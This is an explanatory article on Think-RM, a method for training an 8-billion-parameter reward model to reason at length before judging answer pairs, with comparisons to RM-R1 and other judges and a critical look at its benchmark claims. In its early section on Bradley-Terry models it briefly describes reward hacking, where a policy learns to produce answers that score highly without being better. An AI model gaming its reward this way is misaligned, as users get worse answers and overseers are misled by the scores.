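# Think-RM: training reward models to reason at length before they judge

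## What a reward model does and why Think-RM makes it reason at length

Think-RM is a method for training a language model to judge which of two answers to a prompt is better. The model reasons in writing, often for more than a thousand tokens (words or pieces of words), before giving its verdict. Ilgee Hong and ten co-authors at the Georgia Institute of Technology and Amazon posted the work in May 2025, and it appeared at the machine learning conference NeurIPS later that year. *Think-RM* reports that the judge beat two older kinds of reward model trained on the same data, with a gain of about 12 percentage points on one set of mathematics problems. On conversations like those in its training data, the lead was about a point at best, and one of the judge's two versions had no lead. Chat models trained on its verdicts did better than models trained with a conventional reward model. After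 correcting for answer length, they did about as well as models trained with judges that write short rationales.

### The RLHF loop and the Bradley-Terry model

Reward models are used in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a procedure for training a language model to answer in ways that people prefer. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the standard version. Developers start with a model that has already learned to imitate good example answers. They show people two answers to the same prompt, record which one each person prefers, and train a reward model on those records. The first model, now called the policy, then writes answers to new prompts. The reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the policy towards answers that score well, while a penalty discourages it from drifting away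 from the starting model. People take no part in this last stage, so the policy also learns the reward model's mistakes.

The conventional reward model reads a prompt and one answer and returns a single number, r. Its name, the Bradley-Terry (BT) model, comes from two statisticians who published a method for ranking things from paired comparisons in 1952. The difference between two rewards gives the probability that a person prefers answer a to answer b:

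$$P(a \succ b) = \sigma(r_a - r_b) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_a - r_b)}}$$

Here σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that maps any number to between 0 and 1. Equal rewards give a probability of 50%, a gap of one gives 73% and a gap of two gives 88%. The predictions depend only on the gap, so adding ten to every reward changes none of them. Zeng and colleagues derive the formula by assuming a chooser who perceives each answer's worth plus a random error and picks whichever looks larger. Fitting the model means minimising −log σ(r_w − r_l) over the recorded pairs, where r_w is the winning answer's reward and r_l is the losing answer's. The loss is 0.13 when the winner's reward is higher by two and 2.13 when it is lower by two.

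Hong and colleagues have two complaints about BT models. The first is that they need a lot of good preference data and perform poorly where data are scarce, because they tend to learn patterns specific to the training pairs. The second is reward hacking. Training pushes the policy towards high scores, so wherever the score differs from actual quality, the policy learns to produce answers that score highly without being any better.

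The complaint about data is stronger for small datasets than for large ones. In *Beyond Length Scaling* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), Skywork-Reward, a BT model trained on 44,000 examples, averaged 76.5% over five benchmarks, ahead of all six published generative judges in the same table. But five of those six beat it on RM-Bench, which focuses on subtle errors and misleading style. Hong and colleagues trained their BT baseline on about 6,000 examples at most, which are the conditions that suit BT models least.

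### What goes into a generative reward model, and what comes out

A generative reward model (GenRM) is a language model that writes its judgment as text. In *Generative Reward Models* (2024), Dakota Mahan and colleagues used "GenRM" only for a model that gives its verdict directly, and called one that reasons first a "CoT-GenRM" (CoT stands for chain of thought). Hong and colleagues use GenRM for both kinds. GenRMs are appealing because a language model gains a good deal of knowledge about cooking, code and chemistry in pretraining, and writing out a rationale lets it use that knowledge. Hong and colleagues say such models need less preference data and handle unfamiliar prompts better.

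Think-RM's judge takes a task instruction t, a prompt x (which may be a whole conversation), and two answers, y_a and y_b. It produces a reasoning trace R followed by a verdict s. The instruction is to act as an impartial judge, think step by step, and weigh six criteria. Five come from HelpSteer, a family of human preference datasets, and Hong and colleagues added the sixth, safety.

| Criterion | What the judge should consider |
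|---|---|
| Helpfulness | How far the answer helps with the question or instruction |
| Correctness | Whether it has all the relevant facts and no errors |
| Coherence | Consistency and clarity |
| Complexity | Whether writing it takes expertise or only basic command of the language |
| Verbosity | How much detail it has, relative to what the prompt asks for |
| Safety | Whether it is free of harmful, toxic or illegal content |

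The instruction doesn't weight these criteria or specify whether more complexity or verbosity is better or worse. An expert-sounding answer to a simple question could be rated higher or lower on either. The model has to learn the trade-offs from the human labels during training.

Hong and colleagues trained a separate judge for each of two verdict formats. A binary verdict is either A or B. A multiclass verdict also gives the strength of the preference. Scores of −3, −2 and −1 mean that A is much better, better or slightly better, and 3, 2 and 1 mean the same for B. There is no 0, so a tie is not possible. Hong has published the multiclass judge as *Multiclass-Think-RM-8B* under the user name ilgee, and its page includes the full instruction. Both judges start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta with no special training in long reasoning. They learn to reason at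 length in two stages, first by imitation and then by reinforcement learning.

Anyone can give a similar instruction to an off-the-shelf chatbot, a practice known as LLM-as-a-judge. Hong and colleagues list its known faults, including a bias toward longer answers and sensitivity to which answer comes first. They stress most that a model's ability to solve problems limits its ability to judge solutions, since a model that cannot solve a problem will probably have trouble telling a right solution from a wrong one.

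### Voting over short rationales, or one long trace

Unlike a BT model, which returns the same score however much computation is available, a generative judge can use extra computation. Before Think-RM, the usual way to do this was majority voting, which samples m separate judgments of the same pair and takes the most common verdict. In *Generative Verifiers*, Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues (2024) trained generative models that check solutions and can gain from voting. Using these models to pick the best of several candidate solutions raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems, from 73% to 93.4%. Hong and colleagues call voting "vertical" scaling and their own method "horizontal" scaling, because it puts the extra computation into a single trace.

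Think-RM's argument against voting starts with the length of the rationales, which in earlier GenRMs were at most a few hundred tokens long. That may be too short to work through a proof or a program, connect a reply to something the user wrote several turns earlier, or find a single false statement in an otherwise fluent answer. If a rationale of that length cannot find the error, sampling sixteen of them will not help.

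Voting amplifies whichever way the judge already leans. If the judge picks the better answer on some pair 70% of the time, a majority vote over 15 independent samples picks it 95% of the time. If the judge is right only 30% of the time, the same vote is right only 5% of the time. *Reasoning Planning for Language Models* (2025) proves more generally that, as the number of samples grows, the probability that the vote picks the most likely answer approaches 1 exponentially fast, whether or not that answer is correct.

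Voting across different judges has a related problem. *OSReward* (2026), a study of judges for AI agents that operate computers, found that in 99% of cases at least one judge in its pool was right, but there was no way to tell from a vote which judge to trust in each case.

None of this establishes that longer reasoning fixes the problem. A longer trace helps only if the extra tokens move the judge from the 30% side to the 70% side, which has to be tested. In *OSReward*, more thinking added a few points for the weakest judge and almost nothing for the strongest. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model is near the weak end of that range, so one would expect the method to help it. It is less clear that a frontier model would gain as much.

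How the judge uses the extra tokens also seems to matter. Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained some judges for depth, which means solving the task themselves before assessing the answers, and others for breadth, which means covering many criteria. After imitation training alone, the depth judges scored 0.6 points higher than an ordinary GenRM on questions with a correct answer, but 2.3 points lower on matters of taste. The breadth judges scored 1.1 points higher on taste and 2.0 lower on correctness. After reinforcement learning, the depth judges were ahead of the ordinary one on both, so further training may remove their weakness on taste. The breadth judges were still well behind on correctness.

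One long trace is also cheaper than it sounds. In Hong and colleagues' tests the finished Think-RM judges averaged roughly 1,000 to 1,800 tokens per verdict. Sixteen votes from the baseline that learned from model-written rationales took around 6,000. Sixteen from the baseline that learned from much terser human-written ones took about 1,500, so against that rival there is no real saving. (Votes can also run side by side, while a long trace has to be written from start to finish.)

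Other groups had much the same idea. *Reward Reasoning Models* (Guo, Chi and colleagues, 2025), presented at the same NeurIPS as Think-RM, also trains a judge to reason before it assigns a reward, and *RM-R1* (2026) treats reward modelling as a reasoning task.

### Three traces

Hong and colleagues give three examples of the long traces, and the geometry one best shows how the length helps. The points (0,0), (a,11) and (b,37) are the corners of an equilateral triangle, and the task is to find ab. One assistant answers 315 and the other 363.

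The trace begins with equations for the distances between the points and gets into difficulty. The model wonders whether it has slipped or whether Assistant B has, and then tries something simpler: in an equilateral triangle, turning one side by 60 degrees about a corner lands it on another side. Cheenta's *Points of Equilateral triangle* does this with complex numbers, in which the turn is a single multiplication:

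$$(a + 11i)\left(\tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}i\right) = b + 37i$$

The imaginary parts give 11/2 + a√3/2 = 37, so a = 21√3. The real parts give b = a/2 − 11√3/2 = 5√3. The product is 21 × 5 × 3 = 315. Turning the other way flips the signs of both a and b but doesn't change the product, as LIVE by Po-Shen Loh's *1994 AIME Problem 8* points out, so 315 is the only answer and the judge can reject 363 outright. Comments on the clarity and layout of the two solutions would have given the judge no grounds for choosing between them. Hong and colleagues call the switch of method "divergent reasoning". The problem comes from a 1994 American school competition, however, so it and its answer may have been in the model's training data.

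The paper's example of self-reflection is a trace comparing two assistants' recipes for Tahu Gejrot Cirebon, an Indonesian tofu dish. The model first leans towards B because A's answer breaks off. It then rechecks the sauces and finds that B uses ordinary soy sauce where A uses kecap manis, the sweet kind. It concludes that the dish calls for the sweet kind and turns against B. The reversal rests entirely on the model's recall of Indonesian cooking, because it can't look the recipe up.

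In the third example, a user has asked for a home remedy after swallowing cleaning chemicals, and Assistant A suggests milk, water, activated charcoal and a bland diet. The model's reasoning includes a check on whether this advice would still be safe if the chemical were a strong acid, and a note that the person should see a doctor first. Hong and colleagues call this hypothetical reasoning. The passage confuses acids with alkalis, but it is right to question whether the advice is safe.

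These are hand-picked illustrations. Hong and colleagues do not count how often their judge backtracks or changes method, or how often doing so corrects a wrong verdict.

### GRPO, the algorithm behind both the judge and the policy

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) is the reinforcement learning algorithm that Hong and colleagues use twice, first to improve the judge and later to train a policy on the judge's verdicts. An older method, PPO, needs an additional network, the critic, to estimate how well the model could be expected to do. GRPO gets its baseline from a group of samples instead. The model produces G outputs for the same prompt, each output i receives a reward r_i, and the algorithm computes an advantage:

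$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\hat{\sigma}_r + \epsilon}$$

Here r̄ is the group's mean reward, σ̂_r is its standard deviation (unrelated to the sigmoid above), and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes outputs with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. To limit the change, clipping removes the incentive to push an output's probability beyond a set ratio of its old value in one update, and a penalty discourages drift from the starting model.

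When GRPO trains the policy, each output is an answer to a user. A judge that only compares answers doesn't give each one a reward r_i, so Hong and colleagues compute the advantage from the comparisons. When GRPO trains the judge, each output is a trace with its verdict, and in the binary version the reward is 1 if the verdict matches the human label and 0 otherwise. Each group has eight outputs. If six verdicts are right, each right one gets an advantage of about +0.54 and each wrong one about −1.62. If only two are right, the advantages are +1.62 and −0.54, so a rare success on a hard pair counts three times as much as a routine one. If all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the judge learns nothing from that pair.

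## How the reward model is trained

In the first stage, warm-up fine-tuning, the reward model learns to imitate long reasoning traces. The HelpSteer preference labels come only with short human justifications, so Hong and colleagues had a larger model write the traces.

### Ten traces per pair, of which one survives

The pairs come from HelpSteer2-Preference, which Hong and colleagues say contains 10,000 pairs. Each pair has a human label for which answer is better and by how much.

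1. QwQ-32B, an open-weight reasoning model from the Qwen team, reads the judge's instruction, the prompt and both answers, and writes ten traces, each with a verdict.
2. The filter discards every trace whose verdict differs from the human label.
3. The longest remaining trace becomes the training example.
4. If none of the ten verdicts matches the label, the pair leaves the dataset.

After filtering, about 6,000 pairs remain for the binary judge and 4,000 for the multiclass judge. The multiclass set is smaller because the verdict has to match the human score exactly on a six-score scale. If people scored a pair 2 and the trace ends in 1, the trace is discarded, even though both scores favor the same response.

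Some arithmetic helps in seeing what the filter removes. Suppose QwQ-32B matches the label with probability p on each independent try. The pair then survives with probability

$$1 - (1 - p)^{10}$$

which is 99.9% for p = 50%, 65% for p = 10% and 40% for p = 5%. A teacher that chose between A and B by tossing a coin would lose about one pair in a thousand, yet the binary set lost around four in ten. Either QwQ-32B came down against the human label almost every time on a great many pairs, or some of the 10,000 had no usable label to begin with (ties, for instance). Hong and colleagues don't break the losses down.

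Some of the lost labels were probably annotators' mistakes, and a judge is better off without those. Others will have been for preferences that QwQ-32B doesn't detect or problems that it can't solve. According to ilgee's model card for the multiclass judge, the reinforcement learning stage took its prompts from the same filtered set, so the judge is never trained on the missing pairs.

The filter also has a good chance of keeping a pair that QwQ-32B judges correctly only one time in ten, and the reward model then learns to imitate the one trace that reached the human verdict. The procedure doesn't check the reasoning, so a trace that reaches that verdict through a bad argument can still enter the training data.

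For a fair comparison, Hong and colleagues trained their baselines on the same filtered pairs. This puts the Bradley-Terry model at a slight disadvantage, because it doesn't need traces and could have been trained on any correctly labelled pairs that the filter removed.

### Imitating the trace

Fine-tuning minimises this loss over the surviving examples:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\log G_\theta(s \mid t, x, y_a, y_b, \hat{R}) - \log G_\theta(\hat{R} \mid t, x, y_a, y_b)\right]$$

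Here G_θ is the judge with weights θ, R̂ is the trace from QwQ-32B, and s is the human label. The first term is large when the judge assigns a low probability to the correct verdict given the trace, and the second is large when it assigns a low probability to the trace. The two logarithms sum to the log-probability of the trace followed by the verdict, so this is ordinary next-token prediction on the combined text.

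A trace has a thousand tokens or more and a verdict only a handful, so nearly all of the loss comes from the wording of the trace. The model can reduce the loss substantially by imitating how QwQ-32B reasons, padding included, without judging any better. Hong and colleagues acknowledge that QwQ-32B was not specially trained as a judge and that its traces often contain redundant steps, especially when the filter keeps the longest of ten. They give this as a reason for the reinforcement learning stage.

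### Rewarding the verdict

In the second stage, rule-based reinforcement learning, the judge writes its own traces and earns a reward for each verdict. The multiclass rule adds partial credit to the binary judge's 1 or 0:

$$r_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the verdict equals the label} \\ 0.5 & \text{if it only has the same sign} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Suppose people scored a pair 2, meaning that B is better, and the judge's eight verdicts are 2, 2, 1, 3, −1, 2, −2 and 1. The rewards are 1, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 1, 0 and 0.5. Their mean is 0.5625 and their standard deviation 0.417, which gives these advantages:

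| Verdict | Number of traces | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (exact) | 3 | 1 | +1.05 |
| 1 or 3 (right direction) | 3 | 0.5 | −0.15 |
| −1 or −2 (wrong answer preferred) | 2 | 0 | −1.35 |

Each advantage applies to every token in its output. Training therefore makes the three exact traces more likely, even where their reasoning is poor, and the two wrong ones less likely, even where their reasoning is good. Over many pairs, patterns of reasoning that tend to precede correct verdicts should become more common.

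Training slightly discourages the verdicts that got only the direction right in this group, because half credit is below the group's average. In a group where one verdict has the right direction and the other seven are wrong, the same half credit gives an advantage of +2.47, which is also what an exact match would get among seven wrong verdicts. So partial credit matters most on pairs where the judge still often fails to choose the better answer.

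A group of traces with identical rewards provides no training signal. If the label is 2 and all eight verdicts are 1, every trace receives 0.5, and nothing moves the judge from "slightly better" to "better" until at least one trace receives a different reward. The reward also doesn't measure how far a verdict is from the label. With a label of 1, a verdict of 3 receives half credit, while −1 receives none because it favours the wrong answer, even though it is nearer on the scale.

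### Settings and cost

Both stages ran on one machine with eight A100 graphics processors. Fine-tuning took about an hour and reinforcement learning about three, or about 32 processor-hours in total. That is little compute, but it excludes the trial runs for choosing settings and the earlier work of generating roughly 100,000 traces with QwQ-32B, a model four times the judge's size.

Hong and colleagues fine-tuned for five passes over the data in batches of 256, with a learning rate of 0.00001 for the binary judge and half that for the multiclass one. They then ran reinforcement learning for one pass on the binary judge and two on the multiclass judge, at a learning rate of 0.000002. With 512 pairs in each sampling batch, one pass over 6,000 pairs is only about a dozen rounds of sampling. The penalty for moving away from the fine-tuned model had a coefficient of 0.0001, which leaves the judge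 fairly free to change.

### Why the traces get shorter

The model's reasoning became shorter on every test set during reinforcement learning, a stage where reasoning often grows longer. Accuracy rose or stayed about level.

| Average tokens per judgment | Binary, fine-tuned only | Binary, after RL | Multiclass, fine-tuned only | Multiclass, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 1,336 | 1,019 | 1,573 | 1,184 |
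| HelpSteer3-Preference | 1,588 | 1,125 | 1,665 | 1,333 |
| RewardBench | 2,267 | 1,423 | 2,514 | 1,636 |
| RM-Bench | 3,229 | 1,799 | 3,093 | 1,690 |

Hong and colleagues interpret the shorter traces as refinement, in which the judge drops noise it had copied from QwQ-32B. That may be right, but the reward has no term for brevity, so training could favor shorter traces only if they were right more often than longer ones on the same pair.

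This could happen through a length limit, though that is an inference Hong and colleagues don't make. They capped responses at 4,096 tokens during reinforcement learning. A trace that reaches the cap before giving a verdict has nothing to match against the label, so it presumably earns zero reward, and its tokens become less likely whenever another trace in the group succeeds. Fine-tuning allowed sequences of up to 16,384 tokens, including the prompt, so the judge may well have been prone to exceeding the cap when reinforcement learning began. But the fine-tuned binary judge averaged only 1,336 tokens on held-out HelpSteer2 pairs, which resemble its training pairs. Most traces must have finished well within the cap, so it probably doesn't explain the whole drop.

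In *RM-R1*, a 14-billion-parameter judge that had first learned from another model's traces also wrote shorter traces early in reinforcement learning, then gradually longer ones. A judge that went straight into reinforcement learning wrote steadily longer traces until training became unstable near the end. Think-RM's short run might have stopped before its traces began to lengthen again, and a longer run with a higher cap would show whether it did.

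### Is it the length that helps?

The most distinctive part of the recipe is training on the longest matching trace for each pair. To test this choice, Hong and colleagues trained a second judge on the shortest matching traces. The judge trained on the longest traces was more accurate on every benchmark and produced longer traces.

Think-RM compares training on the longest and shortest traces only for the binary judge. It includes no version trained on a randomly chosen trace, so the results can't show whether the longest traces are better than typical ones or the shortest are unusually bad. The shortest of ten is likely to be the one without checking. The longest traces also contain more text from a stronger model, so the judge had more to learn from, even with the same pairs.

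*RM-R1* approached length differently, training copies of one model with the same data and settings but with length caps ranging from 512 to 8,192 tokens, then testing each copy under its own cap. Accuracy improved as the cap rose. This is decent evidence that longer reasoning helps, but the starting model already tended to reason at length, so part of the gain may come from letting it finish its reasoning.

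The depth and breadth judges mentioned earlier come from Mix-GRM, which Zhang and colleagues released in March 2026, and they show that the structure of a trace also matters. The team had a language model break ordinary rationales into units, each containing a principle, a judgment on that principle and a small verdict. To make a breadth trace, they merged the units from two rationales. To make a depth trace, they had the model solve the task first and then rewrite a few of the judgments in light of its solution. A mixed version used breadth traces for matters of preference and depth traces for questions with a correct answer. All the judges started from Qwen3-8B-Base, with 9,000 examples for fine-tuning and 21,000 for reinforcement learning.

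| Style of trace | Preference, fine-tuned | Correctness, fine-tuned | Preference, after RL | Correctness, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unstructured | 68.2 | 72.2 | 68.9 | 76.4 |
| Breadth | 69.3 | 70.2 | 71.0 | 71.5 |
| Depth | 65.9 | 72.8 | 71.0 | 77.7 |
| Mixed | 70.0 | 73.5 | 72.6 | 78.7 |

Depth traces scored higher than breadth traces on correctness, by 2.6 points after fine-tuning and by 6.2 after reinforcement learning. Length can't explain this gap, because the breadth traces were longer, averaging 711 tokens in the fine-tuning data against 624. In a chemistry example from Zhang and colleagues, the breadth judge preferred the wrong answer because that answer discussed more of the options. The depth judge worked out the reaction itself and chose correctly.

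The mixed judge's results also suggest that rewarding only the verdict can teach a model which kind of reasoning to use. After fine-tuning, 73% of its traces had the intended structure for the question type. After reinforcement learning, 95% did, although the reward did not depend on structure.

Mix-GRM doesn't contradict Think-RM's ablation, because these traces are all much shorter than QwQ-32B's and Zhang and colleagues didn't vary length within a style. But it does suggest another explanation for the ablation's result. If QwQ-32B's longest traces tend to be the ones in which it solves the problem before judging, as in the geometry example, then selecting for length partly selects for depth. Hong and colleagues didn't sort their traces by type, so their result fits either explanation.

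### Two other recipes from the same month

Reward Reasoning Models and RM-R1, which also came out in May 2025, use different sources for the reasoning.

| | Think-RM | Reward Reasoning Models | RM-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 7B and 32B | Mainly Qwen-2.5-Instruct, 7B to 32B |
| Judging traces to imitate | 6,000 or 4,000, from QwQ-32B | None | 8,700, from o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
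| Pairs for reinforcement learning | The same 6,000 or 4,000 | About 420,000 | About 64,000 |
| Reward for right and wrong verdicts | 1 and 0, with 0.5 for direction in the multiclass version | +1 and −1 | +1 and −1 |

GRPO normalizes each reward within its group, so rewards of +1 and −1 produce the same advantages as rewards of 1 and 0.

In their preprint *Reward Reasoning Model* (2025), Guo and colleagues left out the imitation stage, saying that traces of good judging are hard to come by. They trained their judge only on whether its verdicts were right. The starting models had already learned to reason by imitating DeepSeek-R1 (on 800,000 examples, according to *RM-R1*), so the new training only had to teach them to apply that skill to comparing answers.

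Their training pairs also differed. About 180,000 came from questions with checkable answers, where a program could confirm that one response was right and the other wrong, and GPT-4o labelled another 80,000. A large part of the data therefore needed no human preferences, and nobody had to discard a pair because a teacher couldn't reproduce its label.

*Reward Reasoning Model* compares its reasoning judge with one that was trained from the same starting model on the same data but gives its verdict without reasoning, a useful control that Think-RM lacks. At 32 billion parameters, the reasoning judge scored 98.3% on RewardBench's reasoning questions, and the judge without reasoning scored 90.9%. On the harder chat questions, the judge without reasoning scored higher, 85.1% to 81.1%. Their overall scores were less than a percentage point apart.

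RM-R1 is closer to Think-RM, since it also has an imitation stage followed by reinforcement learning. But *RM-R1* describes giving o3 or Claude 3.7 Sonnet the human label and asking for a trace that justifies it, whereas Think-RM's teacher reached its verdicts without seeing the label. With RM-R1's method, no pair has to be dropped because the teacher disagrees with the label, so the training data keeps preferences the teacher would never have reached on its own. The drawback is that the judge may learn to argue for a conclusion chosen in advance.

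RM-R1's instruction is more prescriptive than Think-RM's, which gives the judge the same six criteria every time. RM-R1's judge first classifies the task as chat or reasoning. For a reasoning task, it solves the problem itself and compares the answers with its solution. For chat, it writes a rubric for that question, with weights and a justification, and applies it. When comparing two lists of symptoms of sickle-cell disease, it gave accuracy 40% of the weight, comprehensiveness 30%, clarity 20% and helpfulness 10%.

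The experiments in *RM-R1* also indicate how much each stage contributes. The untrained 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 85.8% on RewardBench. Imitation alone raised the score to 89.0%, and reinforcement learning alone raised it to 89.5%. Reinforcement learning with rubrics and task classification, but without imitation, gave 90.8%, and the full recipe gave 91.4%. The paper concludes that reinforcement learning alone is insufficient, but on these figures either stage alone produces most of the improvement, and the gains from the two largely overlap.

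An 8-billion-parameter Llama model has less reasoning ability for reinforcement learning to build on, so the warm-up may matter more for Think-RM. Hong and colleagues report results for the untrained model, the fine-tuned judge and the judge after both stages, but not for reinforcement learning without the warm-up.

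## How accurately Think-RM judges

Hong and colleagues tested their judges on four collections of answer pairs, with the better answer in each pair labeled. Accuracy is the share of pairs on which the judge's choice matches the label, so random guessing would score about 50%.

### The test sets

Two of the collections are from HelpSteer. The validation set of HelpSteer2-Preference comes from the same source as the training pairs. HelpSteer3-Preference has similar prompts, and its answers were produced in similar ways, but its examples are harder and more varied, with separate sections for code, STEM subjects and languages other than English.

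RewardBench was the first benchmark for reward models and covers ordinary chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning. Many of the questions in its Chat Hard section pair a good answer with a worse one that looks just as good or better at first glance. A high overall score on RewardBench is no longer strong evidence that a reward model judges well. Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) compared 31 open reward models in *Skywork-Reward-V2* and found that models scoring over 90% on RewardBench did not reliably do better on newer tests than models scoring about 80%. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) also note in *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* that formatting gives away the answer to some of RewardBench's mathematics questions. The right solution often has its result in a box, while the wrong one has it after a heading, so a judge can do well by looking for the box.

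RM-Bench is harder to pass that way. Liu, Yao and colleagues (2024) collected 1,327 prompts for *RM-Bench* and had GPT-4o write both the right and the wrong answer to most of them. For mathematics and code, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly and kept one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, they planted factual errors in good answers. In one example, the right answer describes Schrödinger's cat as an illustration of quantum superposition, and the wrong answer is identical except for the word "entanglement". A conventional reward model gave the right answer 4.48 and the wrong one 4.47, but gave 4.66 to a longer version of the wrong answer.

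Every answer in RM-Bench comes in three styles: short, detailed, and detailed with headings and other formatting. Pairing each right version with each wrong version makes nine comparisons per prompt, and in the hard ones the wrong answer has the more elaborate style. The model with the best average in October 2024 got 46.6% of the hard comparisons right, less than the 50% expected from guessing. Hong and colleagues break down their RM-Bench results by subject but not by difficulty, so it isn't clear how much of Think-RM's gain comes from being less swayed by style and how much from finding errors.

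### Think-RM against its baselines

All the judges in the table below start from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the trained ones learned from the same roughly 6,000 pairs. Besides the BT model, there are two CoT-GenRMs, which write short rationales. One learned from the human-written justifications in HelpSteer2-Preference, and the other from the explanations that QwQ-32B wrote after its long reasoning, but not from the reasoning itself. Hong and colleagues also tested both CoT-GenRMs with majority voting over 16 judgments. The table covers only the binary judges, and all figures except those in the last column are percentages.

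| Judge | HelpSteer2 | HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | Chat Hard | RM-Bench | RM-Bench Math | RM-Bench Code | Tokens per RM-Bench verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Llama | 67.47 | 65.29 | 70.95 | 45.18 | 63.79 | 57.10 | 51.19 | 344 |
| BT model | 75.57 | 71.88 | 78.07 | 66.89 | 68.27 | 59.48 | 53.90 | – |
| Human rationales | 80.97 | 72.03 | 80.79 | 66.01 | 67.79 | 59.30 | 51.88 | 102 |
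| Human rationales, 16 votes | 80.11 | 72.16 | 81.81 | 65.57 | 68.11 | 59.15 | 53.61 | 1,535 |
| QwQ rationales | 76.14 | 72.01 | 78.26 | 62.06 | 67.51 | 58.31 | 52.05 | 401 |
| QwQ rationales, 16 votes | 77.56 | 72.19 | 79.28 | 63.71 | 68.55 | 60.42 | 53.27 | 6,341 |
| Think-RM, fine-tuned only | 74.86 | 71.48 | 85.44 | 75.44 | 75.19 | 71.73 | 56.29 | 3,229 |
| Think-RM | 81.53 | 73.28 | 86.35 | 77.85 | 75.06 | 72.25 | 54.68 | 1,799 |

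The largest gain is on RM-Bench's mathematics problems, where Think-RM scored 72.25% and the best baseline scored 60.42%. The section has 529 problems, so a gap of nearly 12 points is too large to be sampling error. Wu and colleagues report that GPT-4o scored 67.5% on the same section, so Think-RM, with 8 billion parameters, was better than GPT-4o at telling GPT-4o's correct solutions from its incorrect ones. Think-RM's lead on Chat Hard is almost as large, with 77.85% against 66.89% for the BT model.

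The most informative baseline here is the judge that learned from QwQ-32B's explanations. It had the same teacher as Think-RM and the same pairs, and it scored 58.31% on the mathematics. Think-RM scored 71.73% after imitation alone. Most of the gain on hard problems therefore seems to come from learning to imitate the teacher's working as well as its write-up. (The working is also much longer, so this comparison can't separate the content of the reasoning from the amount of it.)

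Reinforcement learning barely changed Think-RM's accuracy on RM-Bench, which went from 75.19% to 75.06%. It mainly raised agreement with the HelpSteer2 labels, from 74.86% to 81.53%. Before this stage, Think-RM was behind all three trained baselines on HelpSteer2. None of the baselines had a reinforcement learning stage, so Think-RM's eventual lead there may be due as much to the additional training as to long reasoning. Hong and colleagues didn't train a short-rationale judge with the same reinforcement learning, which would have helped separate the two effects.

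The lead on HelpSteer2 is tiny. All the published scores for that set fit a total of 352 pairs, so the difference between 81.53% and 80.97% would be two pairs.

### Where it doesn't win

On HelpSteer3, Think-RM leads overall by about one point because of the code section, where it scored 80.32% and the best baseline scored 78.70%. It tied with the BT model in the general section, trailed it slightly in the multilingual section, and trailed it further in STEM, at 67.90% to 69.57%. The STEM result is disappointing for a method built around reasoning, but the labels there record which answer people preferred, and that can depend on clarity or tone as well as scientific accuracy.

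RM-Bench's code section gives almost the opposite result from HelpSteer3's. Think-RM scored 54.68%, not far above chance and less than a point above the BT model. Both programs in each pair come from GPT-4o, and one of them fails its unit tests. The judge has to find the fault by working through several hundred tokens of code without running it, and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model may not be good enough at that. Reinforcement learning didn't help, since the score was 56.29% before it.

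The multiclass judge is weaker than the binary judge on most of these tests, but it had less training data, so comparing them directly is unfair. It beat baselines trained on the same pairs on RewardBench and RM-Bench overall. On RM-Bench's code section, however, it scored 51.07%, behind both the BT model (55.58%) and the untrained Llama (51.97%). On HelpSteer2 it scored 76.70%, lower than the 78.12% scored by the judge that learned from human rationales. On HelpSteer3 it was level with the short-rationale judges, and with voting it was slightly behind the better of them.

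### What the tokens buy

Voting over sixteen judgments raised the RM-Bench accuracy of the judge with human-style rationales by 0.3 points. Think-RM was 7 points more accurate than that judge with voting, and used about 17% more tokens. Voting improved the judge with QwQ-style rationales by one point, but used three and a half times as many tokens as Think-RM. For a judge of this size on this benchmark, one long trace is a better use of computation than voting.

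Hong and colleagues don't report results for voting over several long traces, so it's unclear whether voting would make Think-RM more accurate. J1-Llama-8B, another small judge that reasons before its verdict, offers a little evidence that it might. Liu, Zeng and colleagues report that its accuracy on a test of objective correctness rose from 59.2% to 61.9% with 32 votes.

### The headline claims

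The May 2025 preprint claimed state-of-the-art results on RM-Bench, with a lead of 8% over both the BT model and voting. Its results table shows a lead of 6.8 points over the BT model and 6.5 over the better of the two voting judges. The lead rounds to 8 points only against the weakest trained baseline, the QwQ-style judge without voting. The relative improvement would be nearly 10%, so it doesn't explain the 8% figure either.

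The claim to a record depends on how one averages the four subjects. Liu, Yao and colleagues weight them equally, while Hong and colleagues weight each subject by its number of prompts (529 for mathematics, 441 for safety, 228 for code and 129 for chat). The second method puts nearly three-quarters of the weight on mathematics and safety, Think-RM's two best subjects. The next table shows both averages, calculated from the published results for each subject. The results for models from outside Think-RM are from Wu and colleagues' comparison.

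| Judge | Weighted by prompts | Subjects weighted equally |
|---|---|---|
| Think-RM, binary | 75.1 | 71.2 |
| Its BT baseline | 68.3 | 65.7 |
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (conventional) | 72.1 | 70.1 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from Qwen-2.5-Instruct | 73.3 | 70.2 |
| RM-R1, 7B, from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | 77.7 | 72.4 |
| GPT-4o | 74.8 | 72.5 |

Equal weighting reduces Think-RM's lead over its best baseline to 5.5 points. Nearly all other papers use equal weights, and Think-RM compares much less favorably with their results on that basis. Its printed score of 75.1 is five points above the 70.1 for the best model of October 2024, but the gain is only about one point when both scores are weighted equally.

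*RM-R1*, which came out slightly earlier in the same month, has a 7-billion-parameter judge that beats Think-RM by either method. But that judge started from a model already trained to reason and used far more data. The RM-R1 judge of the same size that started from an ordinary instruction-tuned model scores lower than Think-RM by either method. Think-RM got a good result from very little data, but it did not set a record, even among small models. Larger judges were further ahead, and RM-R1's 32-billion-parameter Qwen version scored 79.1%.

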